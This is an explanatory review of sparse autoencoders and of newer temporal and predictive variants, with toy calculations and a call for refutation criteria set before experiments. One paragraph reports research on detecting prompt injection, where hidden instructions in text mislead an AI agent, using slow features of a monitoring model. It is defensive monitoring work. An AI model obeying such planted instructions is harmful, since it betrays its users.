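# Testing claims that a sparse dictionary has learned predictive features

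## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for one to improve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each dictionary entry on its own. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internals as well as its outputs. Since late 2025, several groups have changed how they train SAEs to favour entries that stay active over a stretch of text or help predict what comes next, and they report more meaningful dictionaries. Whether they are right is an empirical question. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to several recent papers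 that call for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often take activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vectors are long. In Pythia-70M, a small open model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), each has 512 numbers.

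Interpreting a model's activations one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Interpreting single coordinates of the residual stream works no better, since there is little reason to expect them to line up with anything meaningful.

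A common explanation is superposition. On this view a network represents more properties of the text than it has dimensions, by giving each property a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check. Two on/off properties share a single number, equal to the first minus the second. Anyone who takes a positive number to mean the first property and a negative number to mean the second goes wrong only when both are on and cancel. If each is on once in a hundred tokens, independently of the other, that happens once in ten thousand. Sharing is cheap as long as the properties are rare, or sparse. (Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Perfectly separate directions produce them too, if they happen to lie at an angle to the neuron axes.)

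### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the sharing. Given an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder. E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the dictionary vectors d₁ to dₘ in the amounts the encoder gives. A feature is one dictionary entry, with its direction dᵢ and its activation fᵢ on each input. The list f is the code for that input. Calling an entry a feature does not imply that the language model uses it. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) went up to about 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet,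 then one of Anthropic's production models.

With that many entries a good reconstruction alone means little, so training also limits how many of them may be active. The early SAEs did this with a penalty in the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that L1 only approximates the number of active features and pushes every activation towards zero, even those that should be large. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so its main loss is just the squared error. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, then applied the limit to the whole batch instead of each input, so that some inputs can use more features than others.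 *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents one of the new predictive methods, describes the procedure in its appendix. BatchTopK pools the encoder outputs for all B inputs in a batch, keeps the kB largest, and sets the rest to zero. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches replaces this selection.

Two numbers describe the outcome. L0 is the average number of features active per input. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

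FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The score ranges from 0 for the constant guess to 1 for a perfect dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, uses the same formula but calls it explained variance. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The features may therefore leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

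### A dictionary small enough to compute by hand

Take activations with three dimensions and a dictionary of four entries:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

In this example, the encoder takes the dot product of x with each entry and adds the offsets −3, −4, 0 and 0. The offset b is zero. The first token has the activation (3, 4, 2). Its dot products are 3, 4, 2 and 5, and adding the offsets gives the code (0, 0, 2, 5). The decoder returns 2d₃ + 5d₄ = (3, 4, 2), which matches the activation exactly. A second token with the activation (0, 0, 1) gets the code (0, 0, 1, 0), and its reconstruction is also exact. Over the two tokens, L0 is 1.5 and FVE is 1.

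If each token is now allowed only one active feature, TopK drops the 2 from the first code, the decoder returns (3, 4, 0), and the squared error is 4. The second token is still reconstructed exactly. The mean activation is (1.5, 2, 1.5), and each token lies at a squared distance of 6.5 from it, so FVE is 1 − 4/13, or 0.69. BatchTopK also keeps two active features across the two tokens, but it picks the two largest values overall (5 and 2), which both belong to the first token. The second token gets an empty code and a squared error of 1, so FVE is 1 − 1/13, or 0.92.

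| Rule | Code of token 1 | Code of token 2 | L0 | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU only | (0, 0, 2, 5) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 2, 5) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.92 |

Between the last two rows, FVE rises by 0.23 at equal L0, although the four dictionary entries don't change. In the higher-scoring row, the code also no longer holds any information about one token.

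The first activation has another exact code, (3, 4, 2, 0), which uses three features where the encoder used two. The L1 penalty is lower for the encoder's code, because 2 + 5 is less than 3 + 4 + 2. But if the model represents two separate quantities that happened to be 3 and 4 on this token, d₄ is an artefact of their occurring together, and we can't detect that from the reconstruction score. The same pressure applies to real SAEs because, as Shi and colleagues explain, one feature for a conjunction of two properties uses less of the sparsity budget than a feature for each.

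### Why there is no answer key

We can check the toy dictionary against the true features because someone chose them, but the true features of a trained language model are unknown, so the field has to rank dictionaries by proxies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) starts from this problem. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would do for SAEs what test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. Templeton and colleagues still had no gold standard the following year.

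Artificial activations do come with known directions, and a dictionary trained on them can reach a respectable FVE while recovering almost none of those directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and co-workers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries on mixtures of them. In one setting the BatchTopK dictionary had an FVE of about 0.67, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among its entries. Random directions lack the correlations and hierarchies of real text, so the count does not carry over to language models. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input, which would be uninteresting even though it could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation.

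Most published comparisons use four kinds of proxy. Reconstruction measures are either FVE or the damage to the model's next-token predictions when x̂ replaces x inside it. An automatic explanation score measures how well a language model can predict where a feature fires from a short description, which a language model wrote after seeing some of the feature's active texts. A probe is a simple classifier that uses one or a few features to predict a labelled property, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. In steering, the experimenter sets a feature to a chosen value while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as expected.

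Explanation scores, probes and steering experiments can each mislead. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" received a high score for this feature, although it is far too broad. A probe tests only for properties that somebody thought of beforehand. A steering experiment can succeed along a direction that is not one of the model's own units.

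The proxies also often rank SAEs differently, especially when the SAEs are similar. When Chanin compared SAEs of very different design, the rankings from different metrics showed moderate agreement, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among SAEs that differed in a single setting, the average was 0.08, which is close to no agreement. A predictive SAE that differs from its baseline by one extra term in the loss is probably closer to the second case.

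### Useful, meaningful, or used by the model

"A better dictionary" can mean three different things, and papers often run them together.

Improvement can mean that the dictionary becomes more useful for some job, such as detecting a topic or changing a model's behaviour. The dictionary should then be compared with other tools for the same job. SAEs have a mixed record on this. Shi and colleagues cite tests by Kantamneni and co-workers with scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and shifted inputs. In each condition, probes on SAE features did worse on average than plain logistic regression. Users can still learn something about the model from a dictionary that does worse than other tools.

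Improvement can also mean that the features are meaningful, so that each fires mostly on one thing that a person can name. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. However, the feature does not fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead.

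The most ambitious reading is that the dictionary's features are the ones the model uses. A good description cannot establish this, because an SAE is trained only on activations and might pick up regularities of the training text that don't affect what the network does with it. Bricken and colleagues raised this worry about their own features and tested it by ablation. They subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution from the activations, and the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. Templeton and colleagues likewise tested separately whether the concept is present when the feature fires and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

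Tests based on reconstruction error and on the model's output can disagree sharply. Shi and colleagues describe a case, from work by Braun and co-workers, in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. Those features helped reduce reconstruction error, but disrupting the direction after the first token of a text barely changed the model's output. A second SAE, whose training also took account of the model's output, used two features for it.

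Shi and colleagues grade claims on a finer scale of six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder can predict a property from the activation better than a guess that ignores the activation. At the highest, an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts what the model will do under changes it was not fitted to. They warn against assuming that each level implies the next, and the same caution applies to the coarser division here. A higher probe score after a change in training is evidence that the dictionary is useful, and perhaps that its features are meaningful, but it is hardly any evidence about what the model uses.

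### Three other ways to get the same result

The new methods add a predictive objective, a loss term that rewards a code for agreeing with or predicting activations elsewhere in the same text. The predictive gain is the improvement that a paper credits to this term, measured against a matched SAE without it. A gain on any proxy has at least three possible explanations other than the one in the paper's abstract.

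The dictionary may have learned shortcuts, because a predictive objective rewards any information that carries over from one token to later ones. This includes the subject of a text, but also the position in the document, the identity of the document and the stock phrases of its genre, which may be much easier to learn. For example, a feature that only indicated "far into a long text" would persist very well.

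Alternatively, the gain may come with worse reconstruction that the reported results don't show. An SAE trained on a second objective is optimized less strongly for reconstruction, and it can drop the parts of the activation that change quickly or fit the new objective poorly. What remains may look cleaner because those parts are gone. The tradeoff is sometimes worthwhile. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested portions of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, reduced a well-known fault in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one. At equal sparsity, the rate of this fault on a spelling test fell from 0.49 to 0.05. Explained variance fell by two percentage points, which Shi and colleagues could report because the developers had measured it. Without FVE at matched L0, a reader cannot tell whether the gain justifies the loss in reconstruction.

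Finally, the winner may have scored best only because of its seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of training. Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 metrics, 4 of which measured reconstruction. On several others, including the standard single-feature probe, each seed produced a different best variant, so a researcher who trained each variant only once would have found a different winner with a different seed.

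## Dictionaries trained to predict or to persist

The loss of an ordinary SAE is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the activations in the training set would not change the best dictionary. Yet a topic or a style usually lasts for many tokens, and a dictionary might separate such things from passing details more cleanly if training took the order into account. Four methods published between November 2025 and September 2026 try this. They differ a good deal in what the code is trained to agree with or predict, and in their reported gains.

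### Agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) complain in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that many features in public dictionaries describe surface details, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. They think it is more likely that the training method misses deeper content than that language models lack it. In a sentence explaining photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words like "plants".

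They turn this into two assumptions. The first is that each activation depends on high-level variables, which are nearly the same for any two tokens of a text, and on low-level variables, which are specific to the token. The second is that the high-level variables alone are enough to roughly reconstruct the activation, and that the low-level ones supply the rest.

The Temporal SAE builds both assumptions into its dictionary. It reserves the first 20% of the features for high-level content and leaves the other 80% for low-level content. Two reconstruction terms, nested as in the Matryoshka SAE, divide the work between them:

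L_high = ‖xₜ − (b + sum of fᵢdᵢ over the high-level features)‖²

L_full = ‖xₜ − (b + sum of fᵢdᵢ over all features)‖²

The low-level features then only have to fit what the high-level ones leave over.

A contrastive loss (InfoNCE) supplies the temporal part. Such a loss rewards picking the true partner of an item from a set of decoys, called negatives. Each training batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens from shuffled texts. Write zₜ for the high-level part of the code at token t, and s for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For pair i, the loss is

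−log [ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

where j runs over all N pairs. L_contr is the average of this over the batch, plus a second average in which the earlier token looks for its successor. The full loss adds α·L_contr to the reconstruction terms, with α = 1.

A batch of two pairs shows how the contrastive loss works. If the codes of true partners have a similarity of 0.9 and those of mismatched tokens 0.1, the loss is log(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.37, in each direction. If every token gets the same code, all similarities are 1 and the loss rises to log 2, or 0.69. A plain penalty on the change from one token to the next would instead be lowest for this useless constant code. The contrastive loss has a narrow range, however, because codes have no negative entries and similarities therefore cannot fall below 0. Even perfect separation of the two pairs lowers the loss only to 0.31.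 For a batch of any size, the gap between a constant code and a perfect one stays below 1 in each direction. Bhalla and colleagues note that the usual formula suits this kind of space poorly, and they sketch a linear replacement.

In a language model, each token's activation depends on all the tokens before it, so adjacent tokens share nearly all their context. Because the negatives come mostly from other texts, a dictionary can lower this loss with features that only identify the document.

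The main experiments use dictionaries of about 16,000 features with a BatchTopK limit of 20. They were trained on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using text from the Pile, a large open collection of English text. A third dictionary, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained for only 20% as many steps, and the evidence from it is a two-dimensional plot.

The evidence for the claimed gain comes mainly from probes. Bhalla and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and trained probes to recover a question's subject (which they call semantics), the particular question a token came from (context), and the token's part of speech (syntax). The Temporal SAE beat ordinary dictionaries on semantics and context, with little or no loss on syntax. Automatic explanation scores did not improve. On Gemma, the Temporal, Matryoshka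 and BatchTopK SAEs all scored 0.83. On Pythia, the Temporal SAE scored 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.85 for the BatchTopK SAE.

Two demonstrations add some practical evidence. In one, Bhalla and colleagues compared the responses that human raters had chosen and rejected in a public safety dataset. The Temporal SAE features that differed most included "crime and malicious activities" but also "transition words and phrases". From the latter, they noticed that rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for chosen ones. With a Matryoshka SAE, they got features such as "specific bicycle components". This is a good example of using a dictionary to find something to check, though counting tokens would also have revealed the difference.

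The other demonstration steered Gemma with 30 features, and a larger model graded whether the concept appeared and whether the text stayed coherent. The Temporal SAE had the best tradeoff between the two. However, Bhalla and colleagues matched features across dictionaries by hand, sometimes loosely. For example, they paired a Temporal SAE feature for words related to Colorado or "colon" with a public dictionary's feature for the state of Ohio. The grader judged each dictionary against that dictionary's own feature descriptions, and they acknowledge that the public dictionary's narrower descriptions may have lowered its score.

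### A part that the context can predict

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make a stronger criticism. They argue that the ordinary SAE loss contains an assumption about language, and that the assumption is false. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

Σₜ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)

where D is the matrix of dictionary vectors, zₜ is the code at token t, and R is the sparsity penalty. Minimizing it is equivalent to looking for the most probable codes given the activations. On this reading, the squared error measures how well the codes explain the data, and the penalty states which codes were probable beforehand. Turning the penalty back into a probability gives

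P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

A product with a separate factor for each token makes the codes independent across tokens. Since the factors are identical, the number of active features should also follow the same distribution at the start of a text and at the end.

Activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B fit neither assumption. The effective number of directions in which they vary grows with position in the text, but stays nearly constant when the positions are shuffled. Projecting an activation onto the 500 before it captures up to 80% of its variance. Context doesn't explain all of that, since 500 arbitrary directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would capture about 22% of evenly spread variance, but the rest is a real dependence on context. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if activations near some point vary in at least as many directions as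 the code has active features, an accurate SAE has to switch features between neighbouring points. A smooth path through activation space would then appear in the SAE's code as a series of jumps.

The probability argument establishes that the loss doesn't reward temporal structure, but not that ordinary SAE features lack it. A prior is only a starting assumption, and the data can outweigh it. Even when an SAE encodes each token separately, the activation it receives contains information from earlier tokens, so its codes can be strongly correlated over time. Later measurements, described below, found a good deal of temporal structure in ordinary features.

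Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, splits each activation in two. An attention layer (the mechanism by which language models combine information from different tokens) compares the current token with the earlier ones and forms a weighted mixture of their encodings. This mixture is the predictable code pₜ. The method subtracts its reconstruction from the activation and encodes the remainder with a TopK or BatchTopK SAE, which gives the novel code:

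nₜ = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ))

Here σ keeps the largest entries. Training minimizes

average over t of ‖xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ)

The sparsity limit applies only to the novel code, and the predictable code can use any number of features. The independence assumption therefore covers only the novel part, where it is more plausible, though Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail there too.

"Predictable" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday use. The current activation determines which earlier tokens the attention layer mixes, so pₜ describes the current token in terms of past ones but is computed with access to the current one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which retrained the method for comparison, reports that the procedure also rescales the predicted code to fit xₜ as well as possible. The attention layer is also large, with about 1.07 billion parameters for 16,384 features.

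The loss doesn't assign roles to the predictable and novel parts, and Lubana and colleagues describe a competition between them. The novel part does most of the reconstruction early in training, and the predictable part does most of it after an unstable phase. In many runs on Llama, the novel part later became dominant again and the predictable part became useless. The researchers stopped this by switching from TopK to BatchTopK. At layer 26 of Llama, a late layer, the predictable part never dominated, and the researchers suggest this is because late layers discard context that the next token doesn't need. The split therefore depends on the layer and on details of training.

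In the trained Gemma dictionary, the predictable part makes up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by vector length, depending on the kind of text. Alone, it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part alone explains 64% to 66%. Lubana and colleagues interpret this as a slow contextual signal alongside a fast one. But a vector that is the same on every token adds nothing to the variance, so a predictable part that was mostly one large, nearly constant vector would give similar numbers.

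Their main results concern the structure of the codes over a text. They split the activations of short stories into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, then compared each half with the codes using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how far two representations agree on which tokens are similar. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half, so they carry some slow information.

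In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, and the other codes showed little of this difference. GPT-5 wrote the stories and labelled the events, and the researchers checked the labels by eye. Similarly, in a two-dimensional map of the codes from 1,000 chat conversations, only the predictable code separated the user's tokens cleanly from the assistant's. Its path through a conversation had a tortuosity, a measure of winding, of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for ordinary SAEs and the novel code. The map also showed a smooth gradient from early to late tokens, so the predictable code also carries information about position.

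The result on grammar is harder to interpret. "The old man the boat" misleads readers because "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues wrote 50 such sentences with GPT-5's help, paired each with an unambiguous version, and compared the average codes of subject, verb and object. The similarities barely changed between versions for the predictable code but changed a lot for ordinary SAEs. The researchers take this stability as a sign that the code holds the correct parse, but a code that simply blurs neighbouring words together would also be stable.

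Only one of these experiments intervened on the model. The researchers assigned nine words to the squares of a 3 × 3 grid and gave Gemma a random walk over it as a list of words. After enough steps, the model predicts only words that neighbour the current one. The researchers then replaced the last token's representation with that of another square. Doing this with the predictable code changed the next-word predictions as the grid required for only 4 of the 9 squares. The main text reports no success with any other code, but according to the appendix, editing the novel code also worked for 2 of those 4 squares. This experiment is the closest the study comes to showing that the model uses what the predictable code contains.

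### A memory for each feature

Both methods decide in advance which part of the code should hold the lasting information. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) lets training decide this for each feature separately. The study begins with ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and asks what happens after one of their features fires. Let p be the dot product of an activation with the feature's direction. The persistence after τ tokens is

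R(τ) = (mean p, τ tokens after firing − overall mean p) / (mean p at firing − overall mean p)

A value of 1 means the signal has lasted in full, and 0 means it has returned to its usual level. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in control texts assembled from sentences of different documents. Past feature activations also helped reconstruct later activations, but only if they came from the same document. Ordinary features therefore already follow lasting content to some extent, so the independence argument of Lubana and colleagues cannot be taken entirely literally.

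The Persistent SAE gives every feature a running state. At each token the encoder computes a sparse code a, as usual, and the state h of feature j becomes

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ·hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ)·aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from h instead of a. Training sets each feature's persistence, λⱼ, to a value between 0 and 0.999. The main loss is still the reconstruction error, with no separate reward for smoothness or prediction. A feature's λⱼ tends to rise if carrying the feature forward helps reconstruct activations at later tokens, and to fall otherwise.

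If a feature with λ = 0.1 fires once with strength 10 and then stays silent, its state is 9 at that token, 0.9 at the next, and soon negligible. With λ = 0.99, the state is only 0.1 at first but takes 69 tokens to halve. A slow feature therefore builds up a large state only if it fires repeatedly or for a long time. At the maximum λ of 0.999, the half-life is 693 tokens, far longer than the 256-token sequences used in training.

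The limit of 20 active features per token applies to *a*, not to the state, which settled at roughly 400 to 500 non-zero entries during training. The dictionaries have 16,384 features, and the main experiments use the same layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B as the Temporal SAE, so the two methods are easier to compare than most.

After training, most features were fast and a small group was very slow. In the study, "slow" means the 1% of features with the highest λ, and "fast" means the lower half. Features with a higher λ also scored higher on R(τ), as they should if λ measures something real. The Temporal SAE's high-level and low-level groups did not separate clearly on R(τ), though this test comes from a competing study and used a retrained version.

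The most interesting claim is that λ can be used to find subject-related features without labels. The researchers joined MMLU passages from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject. Choosing features by descending λ worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels, and much better than choosing at random. But slow features were harder to explain than fast ones, with automatic explanation scores of 0.84 against 0.93 on Pythia and 0.79 against 0.89 on Gemma. Slow features also fired relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the scoring method, which looks for content at single tokens and therefore suits slow features badly. That may be right, but then the usual evidence of meaning is weakest for the features that distinguish this method.

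A second claim concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Gemma-2-2B read records of an agent's work, and a probe trained at the end of the untrusted text was tested on detecting the injection up to 350 tokens later. The test used only failed attacks, so the probe could not rely on a malicious action by the agent. The injection stayed detectable longest from the slow-feature states, while accuracy with the other codes fell towards chance. Some of this follows directly from the states' slow decay. Pushing Gemma's activations along directions built from the slow features also shifted its answer about whether an injection had occurred more than using the other codes' features did. The experiment tested the model that monitored the agent, so it does not show whether the agent itself uses such features.

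### Passages as the unit

A slow feature still has to accumulate information about a text one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead assign one code to a whole span of text, called a chunk. They want features that respond to the same content under different wording. For example, a feature for backtracking in a chain of reasoning should fire when the writer abandons a plan without using the word "wait", but not on a request to wait by the entrance.

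The procedure takes two adjacent chunks A and B from the same document, each between 32 and 512 tokens long. The language model processes them separately, with position numbers restarting for B, because B's activations would otherwise contain information from A. The method then averages the activations within each chunk and encodes the averages, μ_A and μ_B, with a BatchTopK SAE. Three versions of the loss differ in their target (x̂ is the decoder's output, and the formulas omit a small term that revives inactive features).

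Mean-Chunk reconstructs its own input:

L_mean = ‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_A‖²

Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbour, in both directions:

L_cross = ½ (‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖x̂(μ_B) − μ_A‖²)

Joint-Chunk does both from a single code:

L_joint = 1/(1 + α) · (‖x̂_self − μ_A‖² / c_self + α‖x̂_partner − μ_B‖² / c_partner)

The constants c_self and c_partner are the errors from guessing a constant for each target, and they put the two tasks on the same scale. With α = 0.25, reconstructing the chunk gets 80% of the weight and predicting the neighbour gets 20%. The dictionary can use all 65,536 features to reconstruct the chunk, but only the first half of them to predict the neighbour.

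The training target changes what is worth encoding. Suppose each average has two coordinates, one for the subject of the text and one for incidental wording, which varies around zero from chunk to chunk. Let μ_A = (4, 3) and μ_B = (4, −3). Mean-Chunk has to encode both coordinates of μ_A, because leaving out the 3 adds a squared error of 9. Cross-Chunk has an error of 36 if it passes the 3 along but only 9 if it predicts 0, so it does better to ignore the wording. In general, the best prediction under squared error is the expected value of μ_B given A, so anything in A that changes this expectation is useful, including shortcuts.

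Wang and colleagues trained all versions on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with an average of 128 active features per input. They also trained BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs on the same billion tokens. (Both this study and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* weight the Temporal SAE's two reconstruction terms 0.2 and 0.8, whereas the original formula weights them equally, so neither baseline follows the published loss exactly.)

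The reported strengths differ by version. To estimate how common high-level features are, the researchers sampled 1,000 dictionary entries per method and examined ten texts that strongly activated each entry. An entry passed if at least six of the ten shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for BatchTopK. That difference is far too large to come from the choice of entries, but it doesn't show how much the rates would vary between training runs. Mean-Chunk also found 66% of backtracking passages after the researchers had removed the telltale words, while both token-level baselines found under 5%. These figures measure recall, so they don't count false alarms. Cross-Chunk did best at finding the other half of a document among unrelated texts. Mean-Chunk predicts nothing beyond its own input, so its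 gains are evidence for averaging over longer spans, not for prediction.

### What each method predicts

Among these objectives, only Cross-Chunk and the partner term of Joint-Chunk train the code to predict an activation that the encoder has not received in any form. The Temporal SAE encodes both tokens and trains their codes to agree. Temporal Feature Analysis and the Persistent SAE reconstruct the current activation using both past information and the current activation itself. For these three methods, a claim that the code "predicts" what comes next therefore needs a separate test that withholds the later activations.

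"Predictive" has another sense in Predictive Concept Decoders, a method from December 2025. It compresses a model's activations into a sparse list of concepts, and a second model must use that list to answer questions about the first model's behaviour. Correct answers are evidence that the concepts help predict what the first model does, which none of the losses above measures.

| Method | Training objective | What the code must match or predict | Models and layers | Main claimed gain |
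|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE, Bhalla and colleagues | Nested reconstruction plus contrastive loss | The high-level code of the adjacent token, among decoys | Pythia-160M, layer 8; Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, partly trained | Better probes for subject and source question; better steering |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, Lubana and colleagues | Reconstruction from a dense predictable code and a sparse novel code | The current activation, from a mixture of earlier ones | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 (one passage gives 15); Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15, with unfinished SAE training | Codes that follow events and speakers; 4 of 9 grid edits succeed |
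| Persistent SAE, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | Reconstruction from a decaying state with a learned λ per feature | The current activation, from current and past feature activations | Pythia-160M, layer 8; Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; other model sizes for the spread of λ | Slow features track the subject without labels and retain signs of prompt injection |
| Mean-Chunk, Wang and colleagues | Reconstruction of a chunk average | Its own input | Qwen3.5-9B-Base, layer 21 | 34.8% high-level features, against 17.2% for BatchTopK |
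| Cross-Chunk, Wang and colleagues | Prediction of a chunk average | The neighbouring chunk, processed separately | Qwen3.5-9B-Base, layer 21 | Correct partner in the top five for 77.0% of chunks, against 64.1% for the Temporal SAE |
| Joint-Chunk, Wang and colleagues | Weighted sum of both chunk losses | Its own input and the neighbouring chunk | Qwen3.5-9B-Base, layer 21 | None singled out in the abstract |

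## Writing down in advance what would refute the claim

The claim "Our SAE learns better predictive features" is hard to prove wrong. If probe scores don't rise, explanation scores might, and if neither does, the researchers can still show an impressive feature or a layer where the numbers look better. Readers of the paper can't tell how many alternatives the researchers tried. Researchers can guard against this by writing down a refutation criterion before the experiment, which is a result that would make them give up or narrow the claim. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recounts a broader complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that some interpretability researchers prefer building intuition to stating falsifiable hypotheses.

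### From a slogan to a statement that can fail

The researchers first have to decide whether they are claiming that the dictionary is more useful, more meaningful or closer to what the model uses. The word "predictive" most naturally describes a fourth, more modest claim, that the code contains more information about later text.

The plan should next specify a single number to measure, such as the share of variance in the activation 20 tokens later that a regression on the code explains. A team that waits until after the experiment to choose among five distances and three layers has fifteen chances to find a gain.

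The baseline should differ from the new SAE only in the predictive objective. Wang and colleagues came close to this with their two token-level baselines, which share the decoder normalization, the squared-error measure and the batch-wide limit on active features. But conditions can differ even when the settings match. For example, the Persistent SAE's decoder receives far more non-zero values than an ordinary SAE's decoder with the same limit. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds a comparison in which every decoder may use only the K largest values. The Persistent SAE still reconstructed as well as the standard SAEs, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis, which relies on a dense code, lost much of its accuracy. Because the rule for matching models can change their ranking, researchers have to choose it before they see the results.

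The researchers also need to name the smallest gain that matters, since with millions of tokens even a difference too small to be useful can be statistically clear. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a rule that allows for how much room is left to improve. A share has to exceed a baseline share q by more than

m(q) = min{0.1, (1 − q)/2}

The new share must be above 0.6 if the baseline is 0.5, and above 0.95 if the baseline is 0.9, since only 0.1 is left. Li studied vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors, and asked whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match in an SAE trained from another seed. Before measuring the main settings, he fixed the margin, the tolerance for "the same effect", two controls and three comparisons. He marked every later analysis with a dagger.

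A complete claim might then read as follows, with invented numbers:

*On Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, averaged over five seeds, the predictive SAE's code explains at least 0.02 more of the variance of the activation 20 tokens later than the code of a BatchTopK SAE with the same dictionary size, L0 and training tokens. Both regressions also receive position, current token and document identity. We drop the claim if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below 0.02.*

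An interval entirely above 0.02 supports the claim, and one that contains 0.02 leaves it undecided. Undecided results are worth planning for. In one of three comparisons, Li tested whether features keep their names from one SAE to the next, but the available object labels covered too few features to tell.

### What a code adds to the obvious predictors

The quantity in this example is a difference in incremental prediction, which measures how much a code adds to predictors that anyone could have used without an SAE:

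incremental prediction = R²(nuisances + code) − R²(nuisances)

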